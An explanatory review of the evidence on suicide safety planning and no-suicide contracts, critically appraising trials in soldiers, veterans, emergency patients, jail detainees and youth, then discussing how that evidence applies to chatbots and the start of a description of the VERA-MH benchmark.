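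Evidence that if-then plans reduce self-harm is mixed. Paterson, Elliott and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence that implementation intentions reduce self‐harm in the community*, randomly assigned 469 adults to form if-then plans or do a control task, and found no overall difference between the groups after three months. The optimistic title reflects results that depended on participants' mental imagery and the strength of their intentions. Because a safety plan also includes other people and means safety, this trial provides little evidence about the whole intervention, but it casts doubt on whether the if-then format is enough by itself.

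The argument for means safety also depends on crises being brief. If Leila has the items, Nadia's urge may pass before she can get them back. Stanley and Brown cite Daigle's 2005 review of the risk that people will switch to another means. They acknowledge that some will, so moving one item cannot guarantee safety. Unlike the other steps, means safety does not require Nadia to remember or decide anything at two in the morning, but someone must make the arrangement beforehand and keep to it.

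### The crisis response plan and a trial of collaboration

The crisis response plan's card has much the same content as a safety plan, but it also has a section for reasons for living, according to MSRC's *Crisis Response Plan (CRP)*, an article from a military suicide research group. Nadia might write "Biscuit" and "seeing my niece start school" there. Some versions of the safety plan now include reasons for living as an optional seventh step. The card has no separate section for means safety, although Stanley and Brown describe means safety as part of the wider crisis response procedure.

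According to MSRC, patients who discussed their reasons for living and wrote them on the card felt more positive emotion and were less likely to be hospitalized. The hospitalization result is harder to interpret because clinicians help decide who is admitted, and a hopeful conversation might change their impression of a patient without changing the patient's risk.

Lohani, Bryan and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboration matters*, tested whether close collaboration between clinician and patient helps. They recruited 82 adults aged 18 to 50 who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week or had a history of suicidal behavior. Sixty-three had attempted suicide at least once. They randomly assigned participants to a type of suicide interview and a way of making a plan. Participants either told the story of their latest crisis or answered a standard structured interview. They then either filled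 in the Stanley and Brown form mostly by themselves or worked with the clinician on a crisis response plan. All sessions were by video.

Because suicidal thoughts can change within hours, the researchers texted participants a short survey three times a day for two weeks before the session and two weeks after it. Sixty-six people completed the study.

| How the clinician asked | How the participant made the plan | People assigned | Reported effect size for the drop in suicidal thoughts |
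|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own account | Safety plan form, mostly alone | 22 | 0.26 |
| Participant's own account | Crisis response plan, with the clinician | 20 | 0.19 |
| Structured interview | Crisis response plan, with the clinician | 21 | 0.12 |
| Structured interview | Safety plan form, mostly alone | 19 | 0.09 |

Suicidal thoughts became less severe in all four groups. The drops were significantly larger in the two groups that had told their own story. Among people who received the same type of assessment, the type of plan made no significant difference.

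These results give some support to hearing the person's account first, but they do not show that patients can write the plan without help. Even in the less collaborative groups, the clinician explained the form, answered questions and reviewed the completed form. The two plans also differed in content, so a benefit from collaboration could have offset a disadvantage of the crisis response plan itself.

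The trial also had no group without a plan, so some or all of the overall improvement might have happened anyway. The researchers did not measure suicide attempts after the session. The reported effect sizes equal the differences between log-transformed averages, which makes them hard to compare with those of other trials. The statistical model accounted for differences in participants' starting levels of suicidal thinking but not in their rates of improvement. With only about 20 people in each group, the differences between groups are probably less certain than the reported significance levels suggest.

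### What clinicians and patients write in practice

Many real plans are less specific than Nadia's. In *Assessing variability and implementation fidelity of suicide prevention safety planning*, Gamarra, Luciano and colleagues (2015) examined the records of 200 veterans in the Boston area whom staff had identified as high-risk, and found plans for 180 of them. The average plan scored 11.2 out of 14 for completeness and 15.5 out of 21 for quality, which was mostly a measure of personal detail. On their scale, "Read" was boilerplate, "Read a book" was somewhat personal and "Read 'The Great Gatsby'" was highly personal.

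The records less often showed that clinicians had discussed the plan with patients. Only 30% showed that the clinician and patient had worked on it together, and 11% showed that the clinician had later asked whether the patient had used it. Some clinicians may have done these things without recording them.

Each additional quality point was associated with 12% lower odds of psychiatric hospitalization in the following year. A difference of one standard deviation (3.28 points) would correspond to odds about a third lower. The association with suicide attempts was similar (an odds ratio of 0.90 per point), but only 31 veterans made an attempt, and the confidence interval (0.79 to 1.02) included the possibility of no association. Completeness did not predict any of the outcomes.

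Confounding could explain these associations, because someone with two close friends and a regular therapist has more names to list and also more support. It could also explain the result of another study Brown cites, by Green and colleagues, in which more complete entries for people and places that offer distraction predicted less self-harm and fewer suicide attempts.

The quality of entries also differs between steps. Donnelly and colleagues analyzed 266 plans from 61 outpatient clinics in New York State. Trained coders gave the top score to 39% of the warning signs, 20% of the strategies for coping alone and only 10% of the entries about making the environment safe. Another 29% in that last category scored zero, which meant no response. Some of those patients may have had nothing to remove, but a blank entry doesn't show whether the clinician asked.

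Clinicians surveyed for *Suicide Safety Planning* estimated that they included emergency contacts 97% of the time but practiced the plan with the patient only 46% of the time. Planning took about 25 minutes on average. Practice is one of the few chances to discover that a patient can't find the plan or wouldn't call the first person on it. *Context, Timing and Individualized Care*, a study of how safety planning works for patients, families and staff, found that people were more willing to use a plan that felt personal. It recommends keeping plans up to date and letting people choose the format, such as a printed card or a file on their phone.

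Brown warns that clinicians who write many safety plans can start to treat them as forms to complete. *National implementation of advanced training in the safety planning intervention* (Brown, Batdorf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US Department of Veterans Affairs has tried to address the uneven quality of its plans with an advanced course that goes beyond its earlier lecture-style training.

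## How strong is the evidence for safety planning?

The soldiers' trial is the most direct test of whether a safety plan works better than a no-suicide contract. Bryan and colleagues recruited 97 soldiers who had come for an emergency mental health appointment at Fort Carson, Colorado. All had thought about suicide in the past week or had attempted it at some time in their lives. The same four clinical social workers delivered all three kinds of care.

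| What the soldier received | Contract (32 soldiers) | Standard plan (32) | Enhanced plan (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview about suicidal thoughts and past attempts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supportive listening | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crisis numbers on a card | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Referral and a follow-up appointment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Question about keeping safe at home | Yes | No | No |
| Personal warning signs | No | Yes | Yes |
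| Coping skills | No | Yes | Yes |
| Friends and relatives to contact | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for living | No | No | Yes |

The therapist wrote the card for soldiers in the contract group, while soldiers with a plan wrote their own. The contract was mild, because the therapist asked for a prediction more than a promise: whether the soldier expected to be able to keep safe if they went home that day. Apart from that question and the appointment, this group received roughly what a chatbot tries to offer when it replies sympathetically and gives a helpline number.

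Over the next six months, five of the 32 soldiers with a contract attempted suicide, compared with three of the 65 with a plan. One of those three, a soldier with an enhanced plan, died. Bryan and colleagues estimated the proportions at 19% and 5%. The 19% is higher than five out of 32 because the estimate allows for soldiers who dropped out early. The hazard ratio of 0.24, with its interval from 0.06 to 0.96, is based on these eight attempts.

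Suicidal thoughts became less severe in every group. On a scale from 0 to 38, the average score fell from 17.0 to 6.7 with a contract, from 14.7 to 2.9 with a standard plan and from 13.9 to 2.0 with an enhanced plan. The decline was significantly faster with a plan, although at three months the standard plan group had a slightly worse average than the contract group. Soldiers with plans also spent fewer days in psychiatric hospitals. They attended about as many individual therapy sessions as soldiers with contracts, so extra therapy probably doesn't explain their better results.

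Some differences appeared within the first appointment. In *Effect of Crisis Response Planning on Patient Mood and Clinician Decision Making*, the soldiers rated ten feelings from 0 to 100 before and after the session. Ratings of depression fell by 4.9 points with a contract, 17.2 with a standard plan and 11.0 with an enhanced plan. Ratings of the urge to kill oneself fell by about five points in both plan groups. They rose by 2.2 points in the contract group, but that rise was far too small to distinguish from no change.

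An on-call clinician who did not know which care each soldier had received then decided whether to admit the soldier to the hospital. Clinicians admitted six soldiers with contracts, five with standard plans and one with an enhanced plan, although they rated the risk of a future attempt about the same in all three groups.

### How much weight eight attempts can bear

Three soldiers with plans and five with contracts attempted suicide. If one more soldier with a plan had done so, and one fewer with a contract, the counts would have been equal. The plan groups would still have had the lower rate, because together they were twice as large, but the reduction would have been smaller than the reported 76%. Bryan and colleagues used a test that accounts for when each attempt happened and obtained a p-value of 0.028, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if plans and contracts worked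 equally well. A simpler exact test on the raw counts gives about 0.11, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Seven soldiers with contracts and 18 with plans also dropped out of the follow-up interviews, and a few unrecorded attempts among them could change the result in either direction.

The soldiers with contracts seem to have been worse off from the start. They had the worst average score on all four symptom scales in the companion paper, and 66% had previously attempted suicide, compared with 51% of those with plans. When Bryan and colleagues adjusted for the initial severity of suicidal thoughts, the hazard ratio moved only slightly, to 0.29, but its interval widened to between 0.06 and 1.18, so it is possible that plans made no difference. They did not adjust for previous attempts.

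Bryan and colleagues originally planned to recruit 360 participants, the number they needed to compare the two kinds of plan with each other. They had calculated that 96 would be enough to compare plans with contracts if plans halved the number of attempts, and they settled for that smaller goal after an administrative closure stopped recruitment for a year. Their calculation relied on attempt rates from an earlier study of soldiers. At the contract group's rate of about 20%, 96 people were far too few to detect a halving reliably. Only a very large difference can reach statistical significance in a trial of 97 people, so small trials that do reach it tend to exaggerate the benefit. The true effect of the plans is probably smaller than 76%.

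Two of the researchers, David Rudd and Bryan, also earn money from training clinicians to manage suicide risk and use crisis response plans. The person who interviewed soldiers about later attempts did not know which care each soldier had received, which reduces the risk of bias. But the therapists did know, and Bryan had helped train them.

The trial also cannot show that the contract question did harm, because no group received the listening, crisis numbers and referral without a contract or a plan. Soldiers who made plans were not asked the question, but they also worked out warning signs, coping skills and people to contact, and any of these could account for the difference.

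### Veterans and emergency patients

Larger studies have tested the Safety Planning Intervention, usually together with telephone calls after the patient goes home. The best known, a cohort study that Stanley, Brown and colleagues published in 2018, compared Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments that offered safety planning and follow-up calls with others that provided their usual care. Over six months, 3.03% of the patients offered planning showed suicidal behavior, compared with 5.29% of those who received usual care. Their risk was 43% lower and their odds were about 45% lower, which is the figure most writers quote. In absolute terms, that is about one fewer patient with suicidal behavior for every 44 who received the intervention.

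This study was not randomized, though it is sometimes described that way, as in *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk*. Differences between the hospitals or their patients could therefore explain part of the gap. The way staff recorded events, however, may have made the intervention look less effective than it was. According to Bryan and colleagues, the outcome came from reports that the department's staff file when they learn of suicidal behavior. Staff who telephone patients every week have more chances to learn of it.

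ED-SAFE, a study in eight American emergency departments, compared patients who arrived in successive periods. In the last period, patients received a safety plan and telephone calls after discharge. Brown University (2017), where the lead researcher worked, announced a 20% lower relative risk of a suicide attempt and 30% fewer attempts among nearly 1,400 patients. The first figure is based on the number of people who attempted suicide and the second on the number of attempts, so part of the benefit may have been fewer repeated attempts by the same people. The departments also began screening every patient for suicide risk before they introduced the plans, and this or other changes over those years could have affected the results.

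A second study, ED-SAFE 2, tested whether emergency departments could improve their routine care enough to help patients. Engineers and suicide prevention specialists coached staff at eight departments to screen more patients and to write safety plans with those going home. According to the US National Institute of Mental Health's summary, *Emergency Department Intervention Reduces Adult Suicide Risk*, ordinary clinical staff delivered the care. That makes the study a better guide to everyday practice than one in which researchers deliver it.

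The researchers counted patients who died by suicide or needed urgent care for suicidal thoughts or behavior within six months. According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the share was 21% at baseline, 22% while the departments were introducing the changes and 15.3% afterward.

The headline figure from ED-SAFE 2 is a 43% reduction in odds after statistical adjustment. The unadjusted rate fell by 27%, from 21.0% to 15.3%, which is closer to the 30% that NIMH reports. Outcomes did not improve while staff were first learning to write the plans. That delay might mean good planning takes practice, or that something else changed in the final year. The researchers describe a cluster randomized trial, in which chance would determine when each department began, but the registry entry, *Emergency Department Safety Assessment and Follow-up Evaluation 2 (ED-SAFE-2)*, lists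 the allocation as non-randomized. Either way, every department eventually made the changes, and the main result compares earlier patients with later ones.

Nearly all of the outcomes in ED-SAFE 2 were visits for care, and only nine were deaths. A visit is an awkward measure of failure for a safety plan, since going to an emergency department is part of the plan when people cannot otherwise stay safe. Some people whose visits were counted as bad outcomes may have been using their plans correctly.

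### The jail trial

The largest of these studies that randomly assigned individuals took place in two American jails. In *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*, Weinstock, Jones and colleagues (2025) recruited 800 people awaiting trial who had attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts with intent in the past month. They followed the 655 who went home. Of these, 342 had been assigned to make a safety plan in jail and then receive calls from the same clinician for up to six months. The other 313 received standard jail care, which the researchers improved by monitoring people for a year and referring them for help in emergencies.

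The trial's primary outcome was the number of "suicide events" in the year after release. These included attempts, preparations for an attempt, hospital stays for suicide risk, and deaths. People assigned to safety planning averaged 1.82 events per year, compared with 3.11 for the others, a 42% lower rate (the interval for the ratio ran from 0.45 to 0.78). Suicide attempts alone were 55% less frequent.

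Yet about the same share of each group had at least one event:

| Suicide events in the year after release | Standard care | Safety planning and calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 45.3% |
| One | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Two to nine | 25.9% | 30.7% |
| Ten or more | 8.6% | 3.5% |

A person with twelve events counts as much in the main outcome as twelve people with one event each. Weinstock and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit came from people with many events. The result was similar when they capped the highest counts to check whether a few extreme cases had produced it. But safety planning did not delay the first event (hazard ratio 0.94, interval 0.73 to 1.20). For people leaving jail, the results suggest that a plan with follow-up may prevent repeated crises, but they give little reason to expect it to prevent the first one.

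Bryan and colleagues measured the time to a soldier's first attempt, which is most like the outcome on which the jail trial found no difference. The participants were also very different. In the jail trial, 89% had attempted suicide before and 85% had recent problems with alcohol or drugs, so their first event after release was rarely their first ever.

Three people in the jail trial died by suicide, and the cause of ten other deaths remained undetermined. Weinstock and colleagues had not designed the trial to detect an effect on deaths. The difference in weeks of suicidal thoughts (10.4 with safety planning, 12.9 without) fell just short of statistical significance, although they list it among the benefits in their discussion. Psychiatric symptoms and everyday functioning did not improve more with safety planning, which is unsurprising for an intervention meant to get people through crises.

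The researchers also tried to find out why planning helped. They had expected it to work by getting people into treatment, strengthening their ability to cope with suicidal thoughts and increasing their sense of belonging. The groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures, which together explained only about a tenth of the benefit. So the trial is good evidence that the whole package reduced the number of events, but it gives little support to the usual explanations.

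### Pooled results and a British objection

For adults, *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* cites a 2021 meta-analysis that pooled six studies with 3,536 participants. People who received some form of safety planning had 0.57 times the risk of suicidal behavior of those who did not (confidence interval 0.41 to 0.80). The researchers calculated that 16 people would need the intervention to prevent suicidal behavior in one. In the 2018 veterans' study the figure was 44, because suicidal behavior was much less common among its patients. The relative reduction is therefore a poor guide to how many people will benefit in a new setting, where the underlying risk may be much lower.

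The meta-analysis found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts. A safety plan could still be working as intended if people have the thoughts just as often but act on them less. The soldiers' suicidal thoughts declined faster with a safety plan, so the findings on this point conflict.

Pooling results also cannot correct flaws in the original studies. House (2022), in *Self-harm and suicide in adults*, objected that Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists had recommended safety plans for everyone who comes to a hospital after self-harm on very little evidence. The college's report cited one supportive study, a review of 48 patients' notes. House found the other evidence unconvincing or drawn from the wrong population. The veterans in the 2018 study were about 90% men, and staff had identified them because of suicidal concerns, not necessarily because they had harmed themselves. An apparently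 favorable 2020 review based its result on later self-harm on two studies, one of which tested supportive text messages. The only comparable British trial tested an if-then help sheet and found no difference in repeated self-harm after six months.

House was less impressed by ED-SAFE than its own researchers were, and quoted attempt rates of 20.9% with usual care and 18.3% with the intervention. Those rates imply a relative drop of 12%, but the researchers reported 20%. A 20% drop to 18.3% would have to start from about 23%, so House may have mistaken the average for the whole study for the usual-care rate. The objection to the study's design holds whichever figure is right.

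House also argued that a carelessly made plan could do harm. Staff who have met a patient only once may list relatives who are part of the problem. Plans that rely on friends and family leave much of the work to the patient, who may find it hard to confide in anybody. If professional help is also unavailable, the patient may conclude that they have been left to manage alone. This concern is reasonable, particularly where a plan replaces a service, but House acknowledged that nobody had measured how often such harm happens.

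More recent evidence has answered only part of the critique. In the jail trial, 51% of participants had attempted suicide within the previous 30 days, so much of its evidence does concern people soon after an attempt. But they were in American jails, and the trial also included people whose recent crisis involved intent but no attempt. Roncete, Farhat and colleagues (2026), in *Acute‐Phase Interventions After Self‐Harm for Preventing Suicide and Recurrence*, searched for randomized trials that began treatment within a month of an episode of self-harm. They found 60, with 22,654 participants, but too few tested safety planning to pool their results. Bryan co-wrote the review, so this assessment does not come only from skeptics.

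No type of treatment whose trials could be pooled, including cognitive behavioral therapy, significantly reduced repeated self-harm. Safety planning is therefore not unusual in lacking proof for these patients. But a clinician who tells one of them that a plan will almost halve their risk is using a figure measured in other people.

Stanley and Brown, who developed safety planning, have also taken part in much of the research on it. They led the veterans' study, and Brown was among the researchers on ED-SAFE 2. In the jail trial, Brown helped supervise the clinicians, and both he and Stanley rated recordings of the sessions. Inventors often test their own treatments first, and their involvement helps ensure that clinicians deliver the treatment properly. However, results from independent teams would add more confidence than another favorable study involving Stanley or Brown.

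### Does a plan work without the calls?

The veterans' study, the first ED-SAFE study and the jail trial all combined safety planning with telephone calls. In the jail trial, clinicians used the calls to ask about current risk, review the plan and help people connect with services. Any benefit could come from the plan, the calls or both.

Contact after a crisis probably matters in itself. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* notes that only 35% of patients attend an appointment within a week of leaving the hospital. For many of the others, a call might be the only professional contact during a dangerous period. The review also describes early research in which simple follow-up letters reduced suicide deaths.

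Roncete and colleagues pooled seven trials of what they call brief intervention and contact, a broad category that includes meetings, calls, letters, text messages and postcards. More than a year later, the odds of suicide were about a third as high among people who had received such contact (an odds ratio of 0.34, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.79). Findings about deaths are rare, and this one rests on few deaths. The prediction interval, which estimates how much the true effect might vary from one setting to another, ran from 0.07 to 1.62, so contact might make no difference in some places. Repeated self-harm did not fall significantly in the same period.

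Evidence that contact helps does not rule out a benefit from the plan itself. A trial could separate the two effects by assigning people to a plan, to calls, to both or to neither, but none of the studies described above did this. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a narrative review, concluded that safety planning appears to work better with follow-up than alone. That is plausible, but it comes from comparing studies whose patients and methods also differed.

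The jail trial aimed for at least four calls per person, but people completed an average of 2.4, and only 27% reached four. Most had at least one. The plan and calls together reduced events even though many people received only part of the follow-up, so one or two calls may be enough, or the plan may have contributed more than the calls. Comparing people who answered many calls with people who answered few would not show which explanation is right, because those who keep answering may differ in other ways.

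The soldiers' trial is still the best randomized evidence on planning alone in adults. The therapists did not call the soldiers afterward to review their plans. Research staff did call at one, three and six months to ask about suicidal thoughts and behavior, but they called all three groups, so those interviews cannot explain a difference between the groups.

A larger trial, registered as NCT03227991, may already have results. Its protocol, *A randomized, controlled trial of the safety planning intervention* (Boudreaux, Stanley and colleagues, 2021), describes giving emergency patients either a safety plan or printed information about risk factors and warning signs, with a list of crisis hotlines. The main outcome was suicidal behavior over six months, and the analyses were pending in 2021. Syfrah (2017), a website that republishes trial registrations, lists a target of 422 participants and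 a completion date of June 2020. Its entry, last updated in January 2024, lists no publication except the protocol.

Trial results can be delayed for many reasons, so a long delay does not show that the plan failed. But researchers and journals tend to publish favorable results more readily, so a meta-analysis made without this trial may be too optimistic. With about 211 people in each group, the trial could detect a halving of suicidal behavior if around 20% of the people given printed information showed such behavior, but it could easily miss a smaller benefit.

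Another trial, NCT04893447, compares two kinds of follow-up. Patients in Idaho receive safety planning, or a simpler support plan if their risk is low. Some then get calls from a suicide prevention hotline, and others get one call and about 25 caring messages over a year. The registration copied by Syfrah (2021) lists a target of 1,520 participants and a completion date of July 2024, but no results. The results should help health services choose between calls and messages. They will not show how much the plan itself helps, because patients at similar risk receive the same kind of plan in both groups.

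Trials increasingly study safety plans alongside other care. In *Increasing Safety Plan Use and Reducing Suicidal Ideation Among Emerging Adults*, a pilot trial, every participant made a safety plan with a clinician before being randomly assigned to further care. In Britain, *Enhanced psychosocial assessment and rapid follow-up care* describes a pilot combining planning with a fuller assessment and rapid follow-up for people who come to emergency departments after self-harm or with suicidal thoughts. Now that guidelines recommend plans, researchers may find it hard to justify withholding them. Trials like these can help improve the care around a plan, but they leave the effect of the plan itself uncertain.

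### Children and adolescents

The evidence is weaker for young people. In *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents*, Albaum, Irwin and colleagues (2025) looked for studies of safety planning as a treatment on its own. They identified ten, with 1,002 participants whose average age was 15, and could pool the results of five. They found no significant reduction in suicidal thoughts, suicidal behavior, suicide attempts or return visits to hospitals.

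Those results are too imprecise to show that plans do not work. The risk of an attempt was 1.03 times as high with a plan, but the interval ran from 0.12 to 8.88, so the data are compatible with a plan preventing almost nine in ten attempts or multiplying them nearly ninefold. The result for suicidal behavior more broadly was much more precise and is compatible with only a small benefit, of at most about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most of the studies also had a moderate or high risk of bias, and Albaum and colleagues accepted studies without a comparison group.

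Young people may benefit in ways that these outcomes miss. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* describes a trial in which 92% of young patients received follow-up care after a family crisis session that included safety planning, compared with 76% after usual care. Follow-up care is useful, but the higher rate does not show that the session prevented attempts, and the session included more than a plan. The article also cites a study in which young people who felt less able to use parts of their plans, such as calling a hotline, later made more attempts. Low confidence might have made the plans less useful, or it might have been a sign of greater distress.

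Few studies of young people test safety planning alone. *A systematic review of existing brief interventions for youth following suicide attempt* found that ten of 16 interventions included follow-up contact and nine included safety planning. Veeva's *youth partners in care for suicide prevention* describes a trial with a planned enrollment of 1,600 people aged 13 to 24 who have recently shown suicidal behavior or had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent. Both groups will receive safety planning, one within usual emergency care and the other as part of a larger package. The trial may therefore show whether the additional care helps, but it can't isolate the effect of safety planning.

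## How far does evidence about clinicians apply to chatbots?

Nearly all the research described so far concerns people helping other people. Applying it to a chatbot takes an argument like this one:

1. When clinicians used a practice, it helped or failed for a particular reason.
2. The same reason is present when a chatbot does the same thing.
3. So the chatbot will get a similar result.

The first premise is doubtful. Nobody has established whether no-suicide contracts change the rate of suicide attempts, so there is no firm result to explain. Safety planning has better results, but in the jail trial, the mechanisms researchers expected to matter explained little of the benefit.

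Even where both premises hold, an explanation of why safety plans help can apply to chatbots without the measured benefit being the same. One reason Nadia's safety plan might help is that it leaves her less to work out at two in the morning. That would be just as true if a chatbot had helped her write the list, provided the entries were as good. But the 43% lower risk among veterans came from plans that hospital staff wrote with patients and then followed up by telephone. We can't tell from the argument about lists how much of that reduction would remain if a chatbot helped write the plan instead.

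The evidence against no-suicide contracts also applies only in part to chatbots. Someone who has promised to stay safe may hide suicidal thoughts to avoid disappointing whoever asked, and a person attached to a companion chatbot might do this too. But the sevenfold odds of self-harm that Drew found in hospital records would not apply to a chatbot that asked every user for a promise, because they probably reflected which patients the staff chose to ask.

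Reasoning from mechanisms can therefore help identify which responses are worth testing and which look risky, but it can't be used to estimate how many suicide attempts a response would prevent.

### What changes when the helper is a chatbot

A clinician can see that a patient has been drinking and can look up earlier suicide attempts. A chatbot usually has only what the user types. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of chatbots in high-risk mental health conversations, notes that general-purpose chatbots usually cannot verify who a user is or where they are. A chatbot may therefore fail to detect that a user is fourteen, an age at which the evidence for safety planning is much weaker.

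Chatbots also differ from clinicians in follow-up, because a chatbot usually waits for the user to come back. If the user stops replying, the chatbot cannot tell whether they have fallen asleep or are in danger.

Most chatbots also cannot send an ambulance, admit Nadia to a hospital or ask Leila to collect anything from her home. This has one advantage, because some patients hide suicidal thoughts for fear of a hospital stay. Giving a chatbot more power to alert others may bring that fear back. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people with more serious clinical problems were less likely to want a chatbot to escalate a crisis.

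Staff had also already identified the patients in most safety planning trials as suicidal, whereas chatbot users include many people with passing or passive suicidal thoughts. Suppose 0.5% of a group of users would show suicidal behavior over six months without the intervention, about a tenth of the veterans' rate. Even if the full 43% reduction applied to them, about 465 users would have to receive the intervention to prevent suicidal behavior in one of them, compared with 44 veterans.

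Chatbots have some advantages over clinicians. They are available at any hour without time pressure, and people may tell them more. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who believed they were talking to a computer feared judgment less and showed more sadness than people who believed a human was operating it. Whether easier disclosure protects a suicidal person depends on what happens afterward.

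### Trials with chatbot users

No trial appears to have measured suicidal behavior after people used a general-purpose chatbot. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies. The only completed randomized trial among them was a pilot of Jaspr Health, a tool built for suicidal patients in emergency departments, and the benefit it showed was in the care patients received. The reviewers searched databases in December 2024 and added later studies through more limited monitoring, so they could have missed a recent trial.

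Kuta and colleagues did test ChatGPT, but for its effects on depression, anxiety and well-being. For three weeks, 147 adults used a therapy chatbot, talked with ChatGPT or received nothing. On one of two depression scales, scores fell more in both chatbot groups than in the group that received nothing, by a little under half a standard deviation. Differences on the other scale and in anxiety and well-being were not significant. One of the nine questions on the first scale asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, but the researchers analyzed only the total score.

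The trial also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, to reduce the risk of distress. Yet most of the AI users Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed were already receiving clinical care. The trial therefore left out many of the people whose conversations with chatbots cause the most concern.

Other trials have explicitly excluded suicidal people. *Anna vs. Judith*, a comparison of two AI-delivered therapies for social anxiety, excluded people with clear suicidal intent or plans and anyone who had attempted suicide in the previous three months. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* describes a trial of relationship support that turned away people with recent thoughts of self-harm or suicide and sent them links to mental health services. These precautions are reasonable in an early trial, but because of them, good results are weak evidence about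 people in crisis.

Researchers can instead keep such people in a study and add human help. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) set up a procedure for a mental health chatbot to screen users for suicide risk and escalate cases to clinicians. An implementation study like this can test whether the procedure is workable, but not whether it prevents suicide attempts.

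### Therapist, helpline worker or first-aider?

Without trials, companies have to borrow a standard from some kind of human helper, and the choice affects what counts as a failure.

| Standard | What the helper is expected to do | What a general-purpose chatbot usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist | Assess the patient, treat the underlying problem and follow up | Professional responsibility, examination, continuity of care |
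| Trained helpline worker | Judge immediate danger, calm the crisis and agree on next steps with a stranger | A supervisor on duty and a route to emergency services |
| Lay first-aider | Ask directly, listen and connect the person with help | Physical presence and, often, knowledge of the person |

*Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier evaluations often judged chatbots as therapists and found that they fell short. Companies do not offer general-purpose models as therapy, so the paper prefers to start from mental health first aid, which teaches ordinary people to support someone until professional help arrives or the crisis passes. It acknowledges that guidelines written for human first-aiders need interpretation before being applied to a chatbot.

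A helpline worker's situation is the most similar to a chatbot's, because both talk remotely with strangers they may never hear from again. But helpline workers are trained for these conversations and have colleagues to turn to when one goes badly. Judging a chatbot by the standard for helpline workers makes sense only if the company provides equivalent training and support.

The first aid guidelines are more specific about what to say. Mental Health First Aid International's *Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviours* (2021) advises asking directly, "Are you having thoughts of suicide?" It tells first-aiders not to argue about whether suicide is wrong, not to use guilt and never to agree to keep a suicide plan secret. It recommends a more directive approach with adolescents, including, if they are reluctant to seek help, making sure that someone close to them knows.

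The guidelines also describe a safety plan as an agreement between the two people. The agreement should "focus on what the person should do rather than what they shouldn't," specify who will do what and when, and include numbers to call. It should last only as long as the person can easily manage. The 1973 no-suicide decision had a similar time limit, but in a safety plan the person agrees to take certain steps. The guidelines warn against assuming that the plan alone will keep anyone safe.

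This advice comes from expert opinion. As *Cross-cultural generalizability of suicide first aid actions* explains, researchers cannot feasibly assign friends and relatives at random to different ways of helping a suicidal person. For *Re-development of mental health first aid guidelines for suicidal ideation and behaviour*, Ross, Kelly and Jorm (2014) instead asked 41 professionals and 35 people who had been suicidal to rate statements about possible actions over several rounds. A statement entered the guidelines if at least 80% of each panel rated it important or essential, and 164 of the 436 statements met that threshold. In the section on no-suicide contracts, the panels endorsed eight statements and rejected 18.

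The panels endorsed nothing from the sections on removing dangerous items or on passing the time during a crisis. Both are central to the Safety Planning Intervention, so a chatbot that strictly followed the first aid standard would leave out much of what a clinician would put in Nadia's plan. The likely reason is that the panels were deciding what a friend should take on, not what helps in general.

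First-aid guidelines seem the best minimum standard for a general-purpose chatbot, because most of what they recommend requires no clinical judgment. A chatbot can't follow all of them, though, because they say not to leave a suicidal person alone and it can't be physically present. The standard may also be too lenient for the company that runs the chatbot. A first-aider might have a few conversations with suicidal people in a lifetime, while ChatGPT may have more than a million in a week, so a recurring mistake could affect a great many people.

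### When peers write the plan

Chatbots would have little chance of helping people write good safety plans if only clinicians could do it. *Feasibility of Peer-Delivered Suicide Safety Planning in the Emergency Department* (2022) reports a pilot trial in Arkansas that partly tested whether a clinician is needed. Researchers randomly assigned patients to make a plan with hospital staff or with a peer, meaning someone who had survived a suicide attempt or severe suicidal thoughts. The peers had no medical training, but they were state-certified support specialists and received about 12 hours of preparation.

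| Median result | Hospital staff (15 patients) | Peers (16 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the plan (out of 16) | 9 | 12 |
| Quality of the plan (out of 24) | 8 | 12.5 |
| Time spent | about 4 minutes | about 11 minutes |

The graders did not know who had helped with each plan. Patients liked the two versions about equally. The peers' plans may have been better simply because the peers spent more time on them. Four minutes is far less than Stanley and Brown allow, and a chatbot could easily spend as much time as the peers did.

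The evidence of benefit beyond the plan itself is weak. Emergency visits fell significantly in the peer group from the three months before to the three months after, and did not change significantly in the staff group. But the groups did not differ significantly in either period, and the peer group started with more visits, so it had more room to improve. The researchers did not measure suicide attempts as an outcome.

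The trial shows that someone without a clinical qualification can help write a detailed plan, but not that a chatbot can do so safely. The peers worked in a hospital, where a physician had already evaluated each patient and mental health staff had to approve every plan. They could also speak from experience about surviving a crisis, which may be part of why people confided in them.

### How VERA-MH and K-Bench score a reply

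Benchmarks turn professional advice into questions that software can answer about thousands of conversations. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe one from Spring Health, a mental health company. One AI model plays users based on 100 invented people, 90 of them at some risk of suicide. Another model reads each conversation and answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, about whether the chatbot:

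- detected possible risk
- confirmed it by asking
- guided the user to human care
- held a supportive conversation
- kept to the limits of an AI

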